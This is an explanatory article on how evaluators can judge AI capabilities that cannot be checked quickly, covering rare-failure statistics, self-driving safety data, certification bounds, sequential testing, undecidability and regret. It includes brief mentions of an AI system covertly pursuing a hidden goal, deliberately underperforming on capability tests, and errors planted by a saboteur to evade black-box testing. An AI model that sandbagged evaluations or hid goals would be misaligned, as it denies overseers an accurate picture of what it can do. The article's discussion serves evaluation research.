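# Evaluation criteria for AI capabilities that cannot be checked directly in the short run

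## What does it mean that a capability cannot be checked in the short run?

Evaluators usually test an AI system by giving it a set of tasks, comparing its outputs with known answers, and reporting a score. This works well enough for many abilities, such as sorting a list, where anyone can check the result in a second. Other abilities can't be checked this way in the short run. If a company sells a system that predicts events ten years ahead, nobody can score those predictions this year. If a developer promises that a system will almost never make some disastrous mistake, a thousand trials without that mistake may do little to settle whether the promise is true. People usually have to decide whether to use such systems long before the evidence is in, so they need some idea of what would count as success in the meantime.

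### The basic terms

Suppose a hospital is considering buying a program to read chest X-rays. The *capability* is what the program can do across a stated range of work, in this case spotting pneumonia. The *task family* is that whole range, which here means every chest X-ray of every patient the hospital will ever scan, most of whom have not yet fallen ill. A *success criterion* is the condition the program must meet before the hospital says it has the capability, such as missing at most one pneumonia in fifty. The *evaluation period* is the time and the number of tests available before the verdict, say six weeks and 2,000 X-rays. *Ground truth* is the correct answer for each X-ray, here the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed by other means.

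A capability is different from a score on one set of test items, but researchers often report the two as if they were the same (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators always infer a capability from a score, and that the inference depends on a theory of what being capable means. They tested seven open-source language models, one of which had the same accuracy on two tasks. A method from educational testing that accounts for question difficulty gave that model a lower ability estimate on one of the tasks.

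The choice of metric also matters. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) separate the criterion (what makes an output good) from the metric (the formula that puts a number on it). They warn that people who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the formula suits the purpose. For example, if one chest X-ray in twenty shows pneumonia, a program that calls every X-ray healthy is 95% accurate but never finds a sick patient.

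### What an ordinary test takes for granted

To get from 2,000 films to all the films nobody has taken yet, the hospital needs some assumptions.

One is that the cases are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one unchanging pool. Suppose someone draws marbles from a well-shaken jar, putting each one back before drawing the next. One marble's colour gives no hint about the next, so the share of red in a few hundred draws will probably be close to the share in the jar. Forecasting questions often aren't independent in this way. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running test of AI forecasting, gives the example of a record high on the US stock market and a US recession, which are strongly related. A hundred questions that all depend on the same recession provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. *Agentic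 Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that asking the same question about several dates creates the same problem, even if the analyst counts each date separately.

*Stationarity* is the assumption that the process producing the cases does not change over time. It can hold even when the cases are not independent. For example, today's weather depends on yesterday's, but the climate may be steady. The assumption fails at the hospital when it buys a new scanner, or when a new virus changes how pneumonia looks on film.

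Errors are *independent* when one mistake does not make another more or less likely. Suppose two radiologists each miss one pneumonia in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same pneumonia about once in a hundred cases. If they learned from the same faulty textbook, both could miss as many as one in ten, in which case the second opinion would add nothing. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The ten papers would be very reassuring if their evidence were independent, but if they all rest on one unproved theory of how such systems behave, they can all fail at once.

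Errors can also be systematic within a single test. Jo and Wilson describe the simplest model in educational testing, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε that averages zero and is uncorrelated with θ. Under this model, adding questions reduces the error. Jo and Wilson add another term for AI systems because wording, settings and context systematically affect their performance. If one team writes every question in a style that suits the system, adding more questions in that style will not remove the advantage.

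### Five causes of the difficulty

Sometimes a capability cannot be checked in the short run because its results take a long time to appear. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on why AI learns some tasks faster than others, gives the example of a novel diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a population takes years. Similarly, when an AI system devises a business strategy, evaluators can eventually see from the accounts whether it made money, but they have to wait. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds that such long waits also leave evaluators with little data, since each strategy yields only one result.

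Rare failures are hard to check for even when each outcome is immediate. If an AI medical assistant recommends a fatal dose once in 100,000 consultations, a trial of 1,000 consultations has about a 99% chance of containing no such error. The trial would then fail to distinguish the assistant from one that never makes the mistake.

Some task families are also endless. A user can phrase one question to a chatbot in countless ways, and Jo and Wilson observe that test-writers normally try just one. Nobody can draw a fair sample of these phrasings because nobody has a list of them all, and generating extra ones by machine only approximates the real variety. A very large set of tasks can still be sampled if it is listed. At its launch, ForecastBench had a bank of 6,435 questions, which its designers could combine into more than six million pairs, so they sampled 1,000 questions for each round.

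Some work has no agreed right answer. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on measuring AI capabilities, uses "fuzzy" both for tasks whose goal is unclear and for tasks whose goal is clear but whose achievement is hard to confirm. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge reliably from those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and the second kind is the problem. People can reliably say whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down the exact rule. Philosophy and essays on the far future written by an AI system are fair examples of the second kind. Carlsmith points out that people can think and argue about work in these fields but never get to see the answer. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on helping people to oversee AI, explains that this also makes evaluation methods hard to study, because researchers want real-world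 test tasks that people cannot judge unaided but that have a known answer, and such tasks are hard to find.

The remaining cause is that the check may be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient directly tests whether it works, but the patient may die if it fails. An experiment in a petri dish is safe, but its results may not match what happens in a body. The note arranges ways of training an AI to make money along the same scale, from a virtual trading wallet to a real one to the valuation of a whole company. The risk rises with each step, but a developer can learn something at every step.

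For alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, the scale may have no usable middle. The direct test of whether a system far more capable than people is safe would be to release it and see. Bowkis and colleagues emphasize this because science usually relies on correcting its mistakes after making them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and it did no great harm in the meantime. But if people mistakenly believe that a dangerous AI system is safe, they could discover the mistake through a catastrophe.

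Researchers disagree about how much alignment work is in this position. Carlsmith thinks a lot of it resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers can safely get feedback from existing systems. The note identifies the crux as how far lessons from those systems carry over to much more capable ones, and that is itself hard to test safely.

### Why an expensive check is an easier problem

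People often call a task hard to check when checking it only takes a lot of work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) is a set of 20 software tasks that would each take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours. The paper reports 1,300 attempts, marked with automated tests. For some tasks that involved copying a product, an AI agent also operated the finished interface and gave a second mark, and the lower of the two counted. These checks took effort to build, but they give a result within hours of an attempt.

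Effort can also repair a test that has become too easy. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, reported that METR's collection had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. METR was therefore prioritizing updates that would let its tests measure very strong models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, presented evidence from tests of publicly available models. Its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so the effort has to keep growing.

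More money cannot make ten years pass in three months or produce an answer on which experts agree. Rare failures are a borderline case, because a developer with enough money can look for them in simulation. If a system recommends a fatal dose once in 100,000 consultations, a developer who simulates a million should expect to see it about ten times, provided the simulated patients resemble real ones closely enough. Cost still limits checking in practice. The MIT Sloan School of Management reports that AI systems now write more code than people can review line by line, and that the code often ships anyway.

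### An adviser on trial for three months

Suppose a firm offers a research funder an AI adviser that gives probabilities for events up to ten years ahead and ranks research directions by how much they are likely to achieve. The funder has three months to accept or reject the adviser.

| Cause | Ten-year forecasts | Ranking research directions |
|---|---|---|
| Late outcome | Yes. The answers arrive long after the verdict. | Yes. A direction may need a decade to pay off. |
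| Rare failure | In part. A badly wrong probability for an unlikely event may go unnoticed for years. | In part. One ruinous ranking could hide among many sensible ones. |
| Unlimited family | Yes. The funder may ask about almost anything. | Yes. New proposals keep coming. |
| No agreed answer | Mostly no. A carefully worded question ends in yes or no. | Yes. Experts disagree, often for good. |
| Dangerous check | Rarely. Waiting for the answer harms nobody. | Sometimes, above all where the research concerns the safety of powerful AI. |

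The main problem in checking the forecasting job is time. In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts on questions built from public data series at eight distances: 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days. Only the forecasts at 7, 30 and 90 days can come due during the funder's three-month trial. The organisers now release 500 questions every two weeks, half of them from data series, so by the end of the trial the adviser could have well over a thousand scored seven-day forecasts but no scored ten-year forecasts.

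Waiting helps much less with checking the ranking. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the important tasks that people are bad at supervising, since it requires judging both whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. Also, if the funder follows the adviser, the lowest-ranked directions get no money, so in ten years nobody will know what they would have produced. A ranking of ideas in philosophy may never be tested, but a ranking of ideas for making AI systems more capable eventually is, because, as the note on unsafe verification observes, good ideas lead to better benchmark results.

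### Being bad at a task, and being unmeasured

People easily confuse the claim that an adviser is bad at a task with the claim that nobody can yet tell how good it is. The first claim needs a measurement. Karger and colleagues had one in 2024, when expert human forecasters did better than the best language model of the day on the same 200 questions. The models they tested are now long out of date, and the result does not show how good those models were at ten-year questions, because no ten-year question had closed.

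The essay on asymmetry of verification gives a good reason to expect AI systems to be weak where checking is hard. It argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, so developers can give their systems less practice on tasks that are hard to check. But a prediction about skill doesn't replace measuring it. Carlsmith already finds the leading models decent at philosophy, and better than most smart undergraduates, though answers there are about as hard to check as in any field. His impression, however, relies on the same kind of judgement whose reliability is in doubt. Scores from existing evaluations don't settle the question either, if *Benchmarking Real Work* is right that those evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks.

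If the adviser's thirty-day forecasts score worse than assigning 50% to every question, the funder has evidence against the adviser and can reject it for that reason. It may also be sensible to reject the adviser only because none of its ten-year forecasts has come due, but the same objection applies to any human expert whose long-range forecasts nobody has scored.

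## What can a finite set of tests prove?

A finite set of tests can measure a system's average failure rate quite precisely if the tests resemble the cases it will handle later. Tests are much weaker evidence about very rare failures, and they can almost never show that a system never fails.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose an AI medical assistant gets through n consultations without recommending a fatal dose. Assume that the consultations are independent and that each carries the same unknown chance p of such an error. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits the record reasonably well, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

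(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. After n independent trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand consultations without a failure therefore show only that the assistant recommends a fatal dose less than about 3 times in 1,000.

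The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular assistant is safe also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

To show that the assistant fails less than once in a million consultations, an evaluator needs about 3 million consultations without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure is allowed. An assistant that fails exactly once in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through the 3 million without a failure, and even one that is ten times safer will fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. Running 1,000 case histories 3,000 times each would not meet the requirement, because those runs are not independent.

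### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, by its estimate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many critical systems.

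By the rule of three, an engineer would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a requirement ten times stricter: a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

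Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to extrapolate how reliability improves as engineers fix the bugs they find. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures less and less often. In data on some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

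Littlewood and Strigini also derive a formula for how confident an engineer should be after a test with no failures. If the engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the system runs for t₀ hours without failure, the engineer should put the chance of it surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore one half. To have the same confidence that the system will survive another billion hours, the engineer would need to test it for a billion hours without failure.

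An engineer could reach the target sooner by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, but that belief needs evidence too. The development method's past success adds only a little. If the method has succeeded all n times it was used, a similar calculation gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again, which is 90% after eight successes. Running several independently written versions of the program and taking a vote also helps, but experiments have found that it helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because the same inputs are difficult for every version.

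Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system may reach the target if it receives few inputs in use and engineers can test it quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. For an AI system that makes one decision a month, it would be 16 days. But someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than running the test.

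### What self-driving cars have shown

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the year they used for comparison. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far self-driving cars would have to go without a single death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Other questions take more miles, and less serious outcomes take fewer:

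| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

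Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Developers have since collected many of the miles needed after release. The American robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported in June that in 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, regardless of fault, than human drivers in the same areas. In its latest analysis, which covers more than 270 million miles to the end of June 2026, the reduction was 95% for these crashes and 82% for crashes with any injury.

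These differences are too large to be luck. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 48 and Waymo had about 3. A count of three would be unlikely if Waymo's long-run average for that distance were above about eight, and even eight would be only a sixth of the human figure. The comparison comes from the company, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. An important limit, also reported by Quartz, is that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

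The record on deaths is less clear. Waymo's headline numbers combine deaths with serious injuries. Its total is now close to the required 275 million miles, but that requirement assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers every kind of American road and dates from 2013.

Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Alvarez. At that pace, it would take about 53 years to drive the 11 billion miles needed for a car only 20% safer than human drivers, but a much safer car needs far fewer miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised estimates like Kalra and Paddock's for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which cannot be right, since even a car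 with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. If Waymo's cars are that much safer, and the national death rate is a fair comparison, the company could reach that distance about a year and a half after June 2026.

### From one environment to many

Testing cars in five American cities does not establish how they would do in a sixth. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies when tests on some cases justify a claim about a whole task family. In its framework, a task is a distribution of test items together with a judge that scores the system's outputs. A capability is a summary of how the system does on every task in the family, such as its error rate on each task or on the worst one. The evaluator knows the family in advance, can ask the system finitely many questions, and sees only the scores. A method succeeds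 if, for every system, its estimate is within a margin ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ.

Random sampling achieves this for any system when there is a single environment, meaning one fixed distribution of cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of n scores between 0 and 1 misses the true average by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For example, if a hospital wants to know the error rate of its X-ray program to within 5 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong, 738 randomly sampled films are enough.

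Now suppose a health service wants this for 100 hospitals at once. It can divide the 5% chance of error equally, so that each hospital gets 0.05%. Setting 2e^(−2n × 0.05²) equal to 0.0005 gives

n = ln(4,000) / 0.005 ≈ 1,659

films per hospital, or about 166,000 in total.

If the hospitals have nothing in common, no method can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Wu and colleagues prove that for m unrelated environments the total must grow at least in proportion to m/ε², so halving the margin ε quadruples this lower bound. They imagine m questions, each forming its own environment, and a system that gets each question wrong slightly more or slightly less than half the time, as decided by a separate coin toss for each question. Answers to one question then carry no information about any other, and telling "slightly more" from "slightly less" takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts per question.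 An evaluator with far fewer than m/ε² attempts in total must therefore test at least one question too few times to tell. Looking only for the worst environment doesn't help, because any of them could be the worst.

Real hospitals have something in common. Suppose they differ only in their mix of patients, with between 30% and 70% adults and the rest children, so that a child's film at one hospital is like a child's film at any other. The health service can then draw a single pool of films, half from adults and half from children, and reweight it for each hospital. For a hospital with 70% adults, each adult film counts 1.4 times and each child's film 0.6 times. The weighted average estimates that hospital's error rate correctly. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the weighted scores shows that about 3,250 films in total are enough for all 100 hospitals.

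Wu and colleagues measure this kind of overlap with the *χ²-radius* (chi-squared radius). Write pᵢ for the distribution of cases in environment i and q for the pool. The mismatch between them is the average, over cases drawn from q, of (pᵢ/q − 1)². The radius V is the mismatch for the worst-served environment when the evaluator has chosen the best possible pool. Wu and colleagues show that a number of tests on the order of

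(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough. In the example V is at most 0.16, so the pool serves 100 hospitals almost as well as it would serve one. If no two hospitals shared any kind of patient, V would be m − 1, and the cost would again grow in proportion to the number of hospitals. A similar method works for some infinite families, if every environment in the family is close to one on a finite list.

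They also prove that these costs are largely unavoidable. The log m remains even when the environments overlap well. The dependence on V also remains, as long as no environment has too many cases that are extremely rare in the pool. Whether it remains without that condition is an open problem.

The saving depends on knowledge that evaluators often lack. The health service has to know each hospital's mix of patients, and one hospital with an unusual scanner would break the assumption that similar patients produce similar films. Evaluators only partly know some families, such as the uses of a general chatbot, and Wu and colleagues leave those to future work.

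### Why correct sums do not prove correct arithmetic

An error rate is an average, but some claims are about every case. For example, a program that can add should get every sum right. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, cannot in general certify such claims.

There are 10²⁰ sums of two numbers with up to ten digits each. Suppose one program gets them all right, and another is identical except that it gives wrong answers for a block of a million consecutive sums in the full list. If the block is in a random place, an evaluator who tries a billion sums has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. Otherwise, the two programs give the same answers to every test, so the evaluator's verdict on whether a program is always right will be wrong for one of them.

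Wu and colleagues' theorem generalises this argument. It concerns programs that take n bits as input, and so have 2ⁿ possible inputs. To estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, any method that works at least two thirds of the time for every program needs on the order of 2ⁿ/M tests. This holds even if the program must be small. Checking whether an input lies inside the block takes only two comparisons, so a very simple program can contain many errors that tests miss. Even when the number of tests exceeds the length of the program's description, it can be too small to give the estimate.

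If the evaluator drew the billion correct sums at random, the rule of three still puts the error rate below about 3 in a billion. That would be low enough for most calculator users, but not for someone who worries that a saboteur planted the block, because the saboteur knows where it is.

Certification becomes possible again when the evaluator knows enough about how the system can go wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of ones in a chosen set of input bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, the chance that a wrong one passes 20 random tests is about one in a million.

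The theorem covers Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks. Such results wouldn't show that errors in real language models are hidden in this way. The models' arithmetic mistakes may well follow patterns, such as getting worse as the numbers get longer, and an evaluator who knew the pattern could test the cases where it predicts errors. But the evaluator would need evidence for the pattern other than a list of correct answers.

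### Stopping early

The calculations for the hospitals fix the number of tests in advance. Evaluators would often prefer to watch the results come in and stop once they are convincing. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the error rate above the intended 5%, because each extra look at the results is another chance to get a convincing result by luck.

*Sequential tests* let evaluators check the results after every case without weakening the guarantee. Suppose a hospital wants evidence that its X-ray program errs on fewer than 10% of films, and suspects that the true rate is closer to 2%. It starts a running score at 1, multiplying it by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, after each correct reading and by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, after each error. These factors compare how likely each result is at an error rate of 2% and at one of 10%. If the true rate is 10% or more, the score does not grow on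 average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check after every film and stop when the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the error rate is below 10%.

A program that makes no errors passes after 36 films. For each error, it must read about 19 more films correctly. A test of fixed length would need only 29 films, all read correctly, but a single error would fail the program, and the hospital could not make up for it simply by adding more films.

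*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies this mathematics to single runs of AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. A second program, the verifier, scores each step, and the method turns those scores into a running measure of evidence that the run will fail. The user sets a limit on how often the method may wrongly flag a run that would have succeeded, and with high probability the limit holds however many steps the run takes. The right factors are unknown in practice, so the method uses a few hundred earlier runs with known results to estimate them and to set the stopping threshold. It therefore relies on new runs resembling the earlier ones. On one dataset, stopping the runs that seemed likely to fail kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the computation.

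Stopping early saves the most tests when the answer is obvious. Wu and colleagues show that distinguishing two error rates separated by a small gap ε, on either side of one half, takes on the order of 1/ε² tests on average, whatever the stopping rule. When failures are rare, stopping early can speed up rejection but not acceptance. An evaluator may reject an assistant after its second fatal recommendation in 1,000 consultations, but accepting one as a one-in-a-million system takes about 3 million consultations without a fatal recommendation. With fewer, an assistant that fails exactly once in a million consultations would have more than a 5% chance of the same clean record.

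### What undecidability adds

An evaluator who can read a system's code can try to prove that it always behaves as intended, rather than relying on tests alone. But *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) applies the theorem to AI agents that must follow rules. Suppose an agent acts harmlessly while it runs another program, X, in the background, and breaks a rule as soon as X finishes. This agent always obeys the rule only if X never finishes. A checker that worked for every agent could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so no such checker exists.

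Jilk says this does not rule out a proof about a particular agent. An agent that never does anything, for example, clearly obeys most rules. Developers can choose a design they can prove things about. Jilk describes one in which a small separate program checks each action the agent proposes and blocks the forbidden ones. Developers could verify this program once and keep it while the agent changes.

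*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting automatic certificate. The proof rules out only a general procedure for all such systems, so engineers may still be able to prove a particular kind of rewrite safe. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, although answering it may take an impossible amount of computation.

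Unlike Wu and colleagues' theorem, undecidability therefore rules out a universal checker even for evaluators with full access to the code. It has no bearing on how likely any actual system is to fail, and it doesn't make statistical tests less informative. For a real product, a problem that Littlewood and Strigini raise about proofs in general may matter more in practice. A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

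### Showing that a capability is present or absent

A single failure disproves the claim that a system never fails, but no number of successes proves it. A single success does prove that a system is able to do something, such as break into a well-defended computer. If the system fails, it may still have the ability, because the evaluator may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

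*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes evaluations as setting a lower bound on what a system can do but no upper bound. In its best example, the now-outdated language model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of software flaw) in one benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better *scaffolding* (the tools and instructions that surround a model). It exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several, so the low score was mostly due to the earlier set-up.

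A system may pass a test without having the capability it tests for, because it guessed a yes-or-no answer or saw the solution during training. Evaluators should therefore use tasks that are very hard to pass by accident. One success shows only that the system can do that task under those conditions, so an evaluator who wants to claim a capability across a task family has to sample the family. Barnett and Thiergart note that a score of 60% on a set of security questions predicts performance on more questions from that set, but that real attacks do not come from it.

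A failed test is stronger evidence that a system lacks a capability when the evaluator has tried harder to elicit it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failure alone is not strong evidence, since nobody has a principled way to tell when a system is performing as well as it can. Their argument seems right for a quick test with standard instructions. It is less convincing when several skilled teams have spent months retraining the system and building tools for it, although even they cannot try everything.

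Evaluators can also make a narrower claim. To show that criminals could not misuse a system, they only have to be better than the criminals at drawing out its abilities, not find everything it could ever do. They may have advantages, such as versions without safety training, but these disappear if the system leaks. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle, but doubt that evaluators met the standard at the time of writing. Being better than criminals at this also gives no protection against a system that deliberately does badly on the test, because it may later use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out.

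## Which weaker criteria are available, and when is one still worth having?

Evaluators who cannot show that a system is correct in every case have to accept a weaker criterion. They can ask for success in most cases, results at least as good as someone else's, a claim that nobody has refuted yet, or a system that will be right eventually. Some of these are very useful, but others are so weak that every system meets them.

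### Most cases instead of every case

*Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, requires a low error rate instead of perfection. It applies to choosing from a set of candidates, such as several programs that could read a hospital's X-rays. The *risk* of a program h is the probability that it misreads a randomly drawn film:

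Risk(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y)

Here x is the film and y is the correct diagnosis. Suppose the hospital picks a program after seeing how each candidate reads n films. Its method of choosing is probably approximately correct if, for every margin ε and every chance of error δ, there is some n such that, whatever the mix of patients, the chosen program's risk is within ε of the lowest risk among the candidates with probability at least 1 − δ.

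Choosing from a larger set takes more evidence. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the choice to picking an archer for a competition after each candidate has taken one shot. If a poor archer hits the bullseye once in 100 shots on average, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 poor archers will hit it, and that archer may be picked over a good one.

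Suppose the hospital knows that one of its candidates never errs, and it picks any candidate that reads all n films correctly. A program with a risk above 2% has at most an e^(−0.02n) chance of passing this test. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one such program passes is at most 1,000 × e^(−0.02n), which falls to 5% at about 495 films. For a single program, the rule of three gives about 150 films, so testing 1,000 candidates takes only about three times as many films as testing one. But a developer who tries 1,000 versions of a model and reports the best score as if there had been only one makes the archery mistake.

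The hospital gives up any promise about particular patients. A program with a risk of 2% could misread every film from a group that makes up 2% of the patients. The guarantee also holds only if the films are i.i.d. If all the candidates are poor, the chosen one will be poor too.

### No worse than the alternative

Sometimes a buyer only needs to know whether a system does at least as well as whatever it would replace. Kalra and Paddock compared self-driving cars with human drivers this way. This criterion shows whether switching would be an improvement, but it sets no minimum standard, so a program that merely matches careless radiologists would pass.

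*Regret* makes the comparison precise for systems that make decisions repeatedly. As Seldin defines it, regret compares a system with the best rule in hindsight from a restricted set. Suppose a research funder has ten human advisers and an AI system that combines their forecasts. They face 1,000 yes-or-no questions in turn, and learn each answer before the next question. The loss on a question is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 70% loses 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. The system's regret is then

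regret = system's total loss − total loss of the best single adviser

The system can use a method called *exponential weighting*, or Hedge. It starts by giving every adviser a weight of 1, and it forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities. After each answer, it multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η controls how quickly it reacts. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates a 2006 theorem by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi about this method. For N advisers, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1,

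regret ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8

The proof uses a lower and an upper limit on the final total weight. L is the system's total loss, and L* is the best adviser's. The final total weight is at least e^(−ηL*), because the best adviser alone still has that much. It is at most N × e^(−ηL + Tη²/8), because whenever the system does badly, the advisers with most of the weight have done badly too and lose some of that weight. Combining these limits and taking logarithms gives the result.

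Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √(T ln N / 2). With ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so an adviser who is completely wrong loses about 13% of their weight. The bound is

√(1,000 × 2.303 / 2) ≈ 34

units of loss in total, or 0.034 a round. With a million advisers, it would still be only about 83.

Unlike PAC learning, this result doesn't assume that the cases are i.i.d. It holds even if an opponent chooses the answers to make the system look as bad as possible. But the system has to find out the answers as it goes, so the method doesn't help with ten-year forecasts in a three-month trial.

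Low regret also shows little if the advisers are poor. Someone who knows nothing can always say 50% and lose exactly 500 over 1,000 questions. If the best of the ten advisers loses 600, the system can lose 634 and still be within the bound. The funder could add "always say 50%" as an eleventh adviser, which would limit the system's loss to about 535, but a system with no skill could also stay within that limit.

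Comparing the system with a single adviser can be too easy a test in another way. Suppose one adviser is right on every odd-numbered question and wrong on every even-numbered one, and another is the reverse. Each loses 500. A system that also loses 500 has no regret relative to these two, although it could have lost nothing by alternating between them.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used regret to test language models. In most of its decision problems, the models' average regret per round shrank as the number of rounds grew. In some simple cases, however, the average regret of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, did not shrink.

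### Not yet refuted

A claim is refutable if, when it is false, some finite record would prove it false. For example, the claim that an AI medical assistant never recommends a fatal dose is refutable. An evaluator who cannot prove this claim can at least require that tests have failed to refute it.

Surviving tests means little if the tests were unlikely to find a fault, and a claim that nobody has tested is also unrefuted. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, discusses the claim that all ravens are black. If a demon always hides a white raven from the observer, the claim is false but the observer never sees it refuted. An AI system's fault could stay hidden in the same way if it appears only outside tests. Evaluators who rely on a claim being unrefuted therefore have to assume that their tests could reveal a fault.

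Claims about rates are not strictly refutable. A fair coin can land heads every time, as Lin notes in *Unified Inductive Logic* (2024), and an assistant that errs once in a million consultations could err in each of its first ten. An evaluator who saw that record should still reject the claimed rate, though there is a small chance that this would be a mistake. A finite record also cannot refute the claim that something will happen eventually, such as that a line of research will one day succeed.

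### Right eventually

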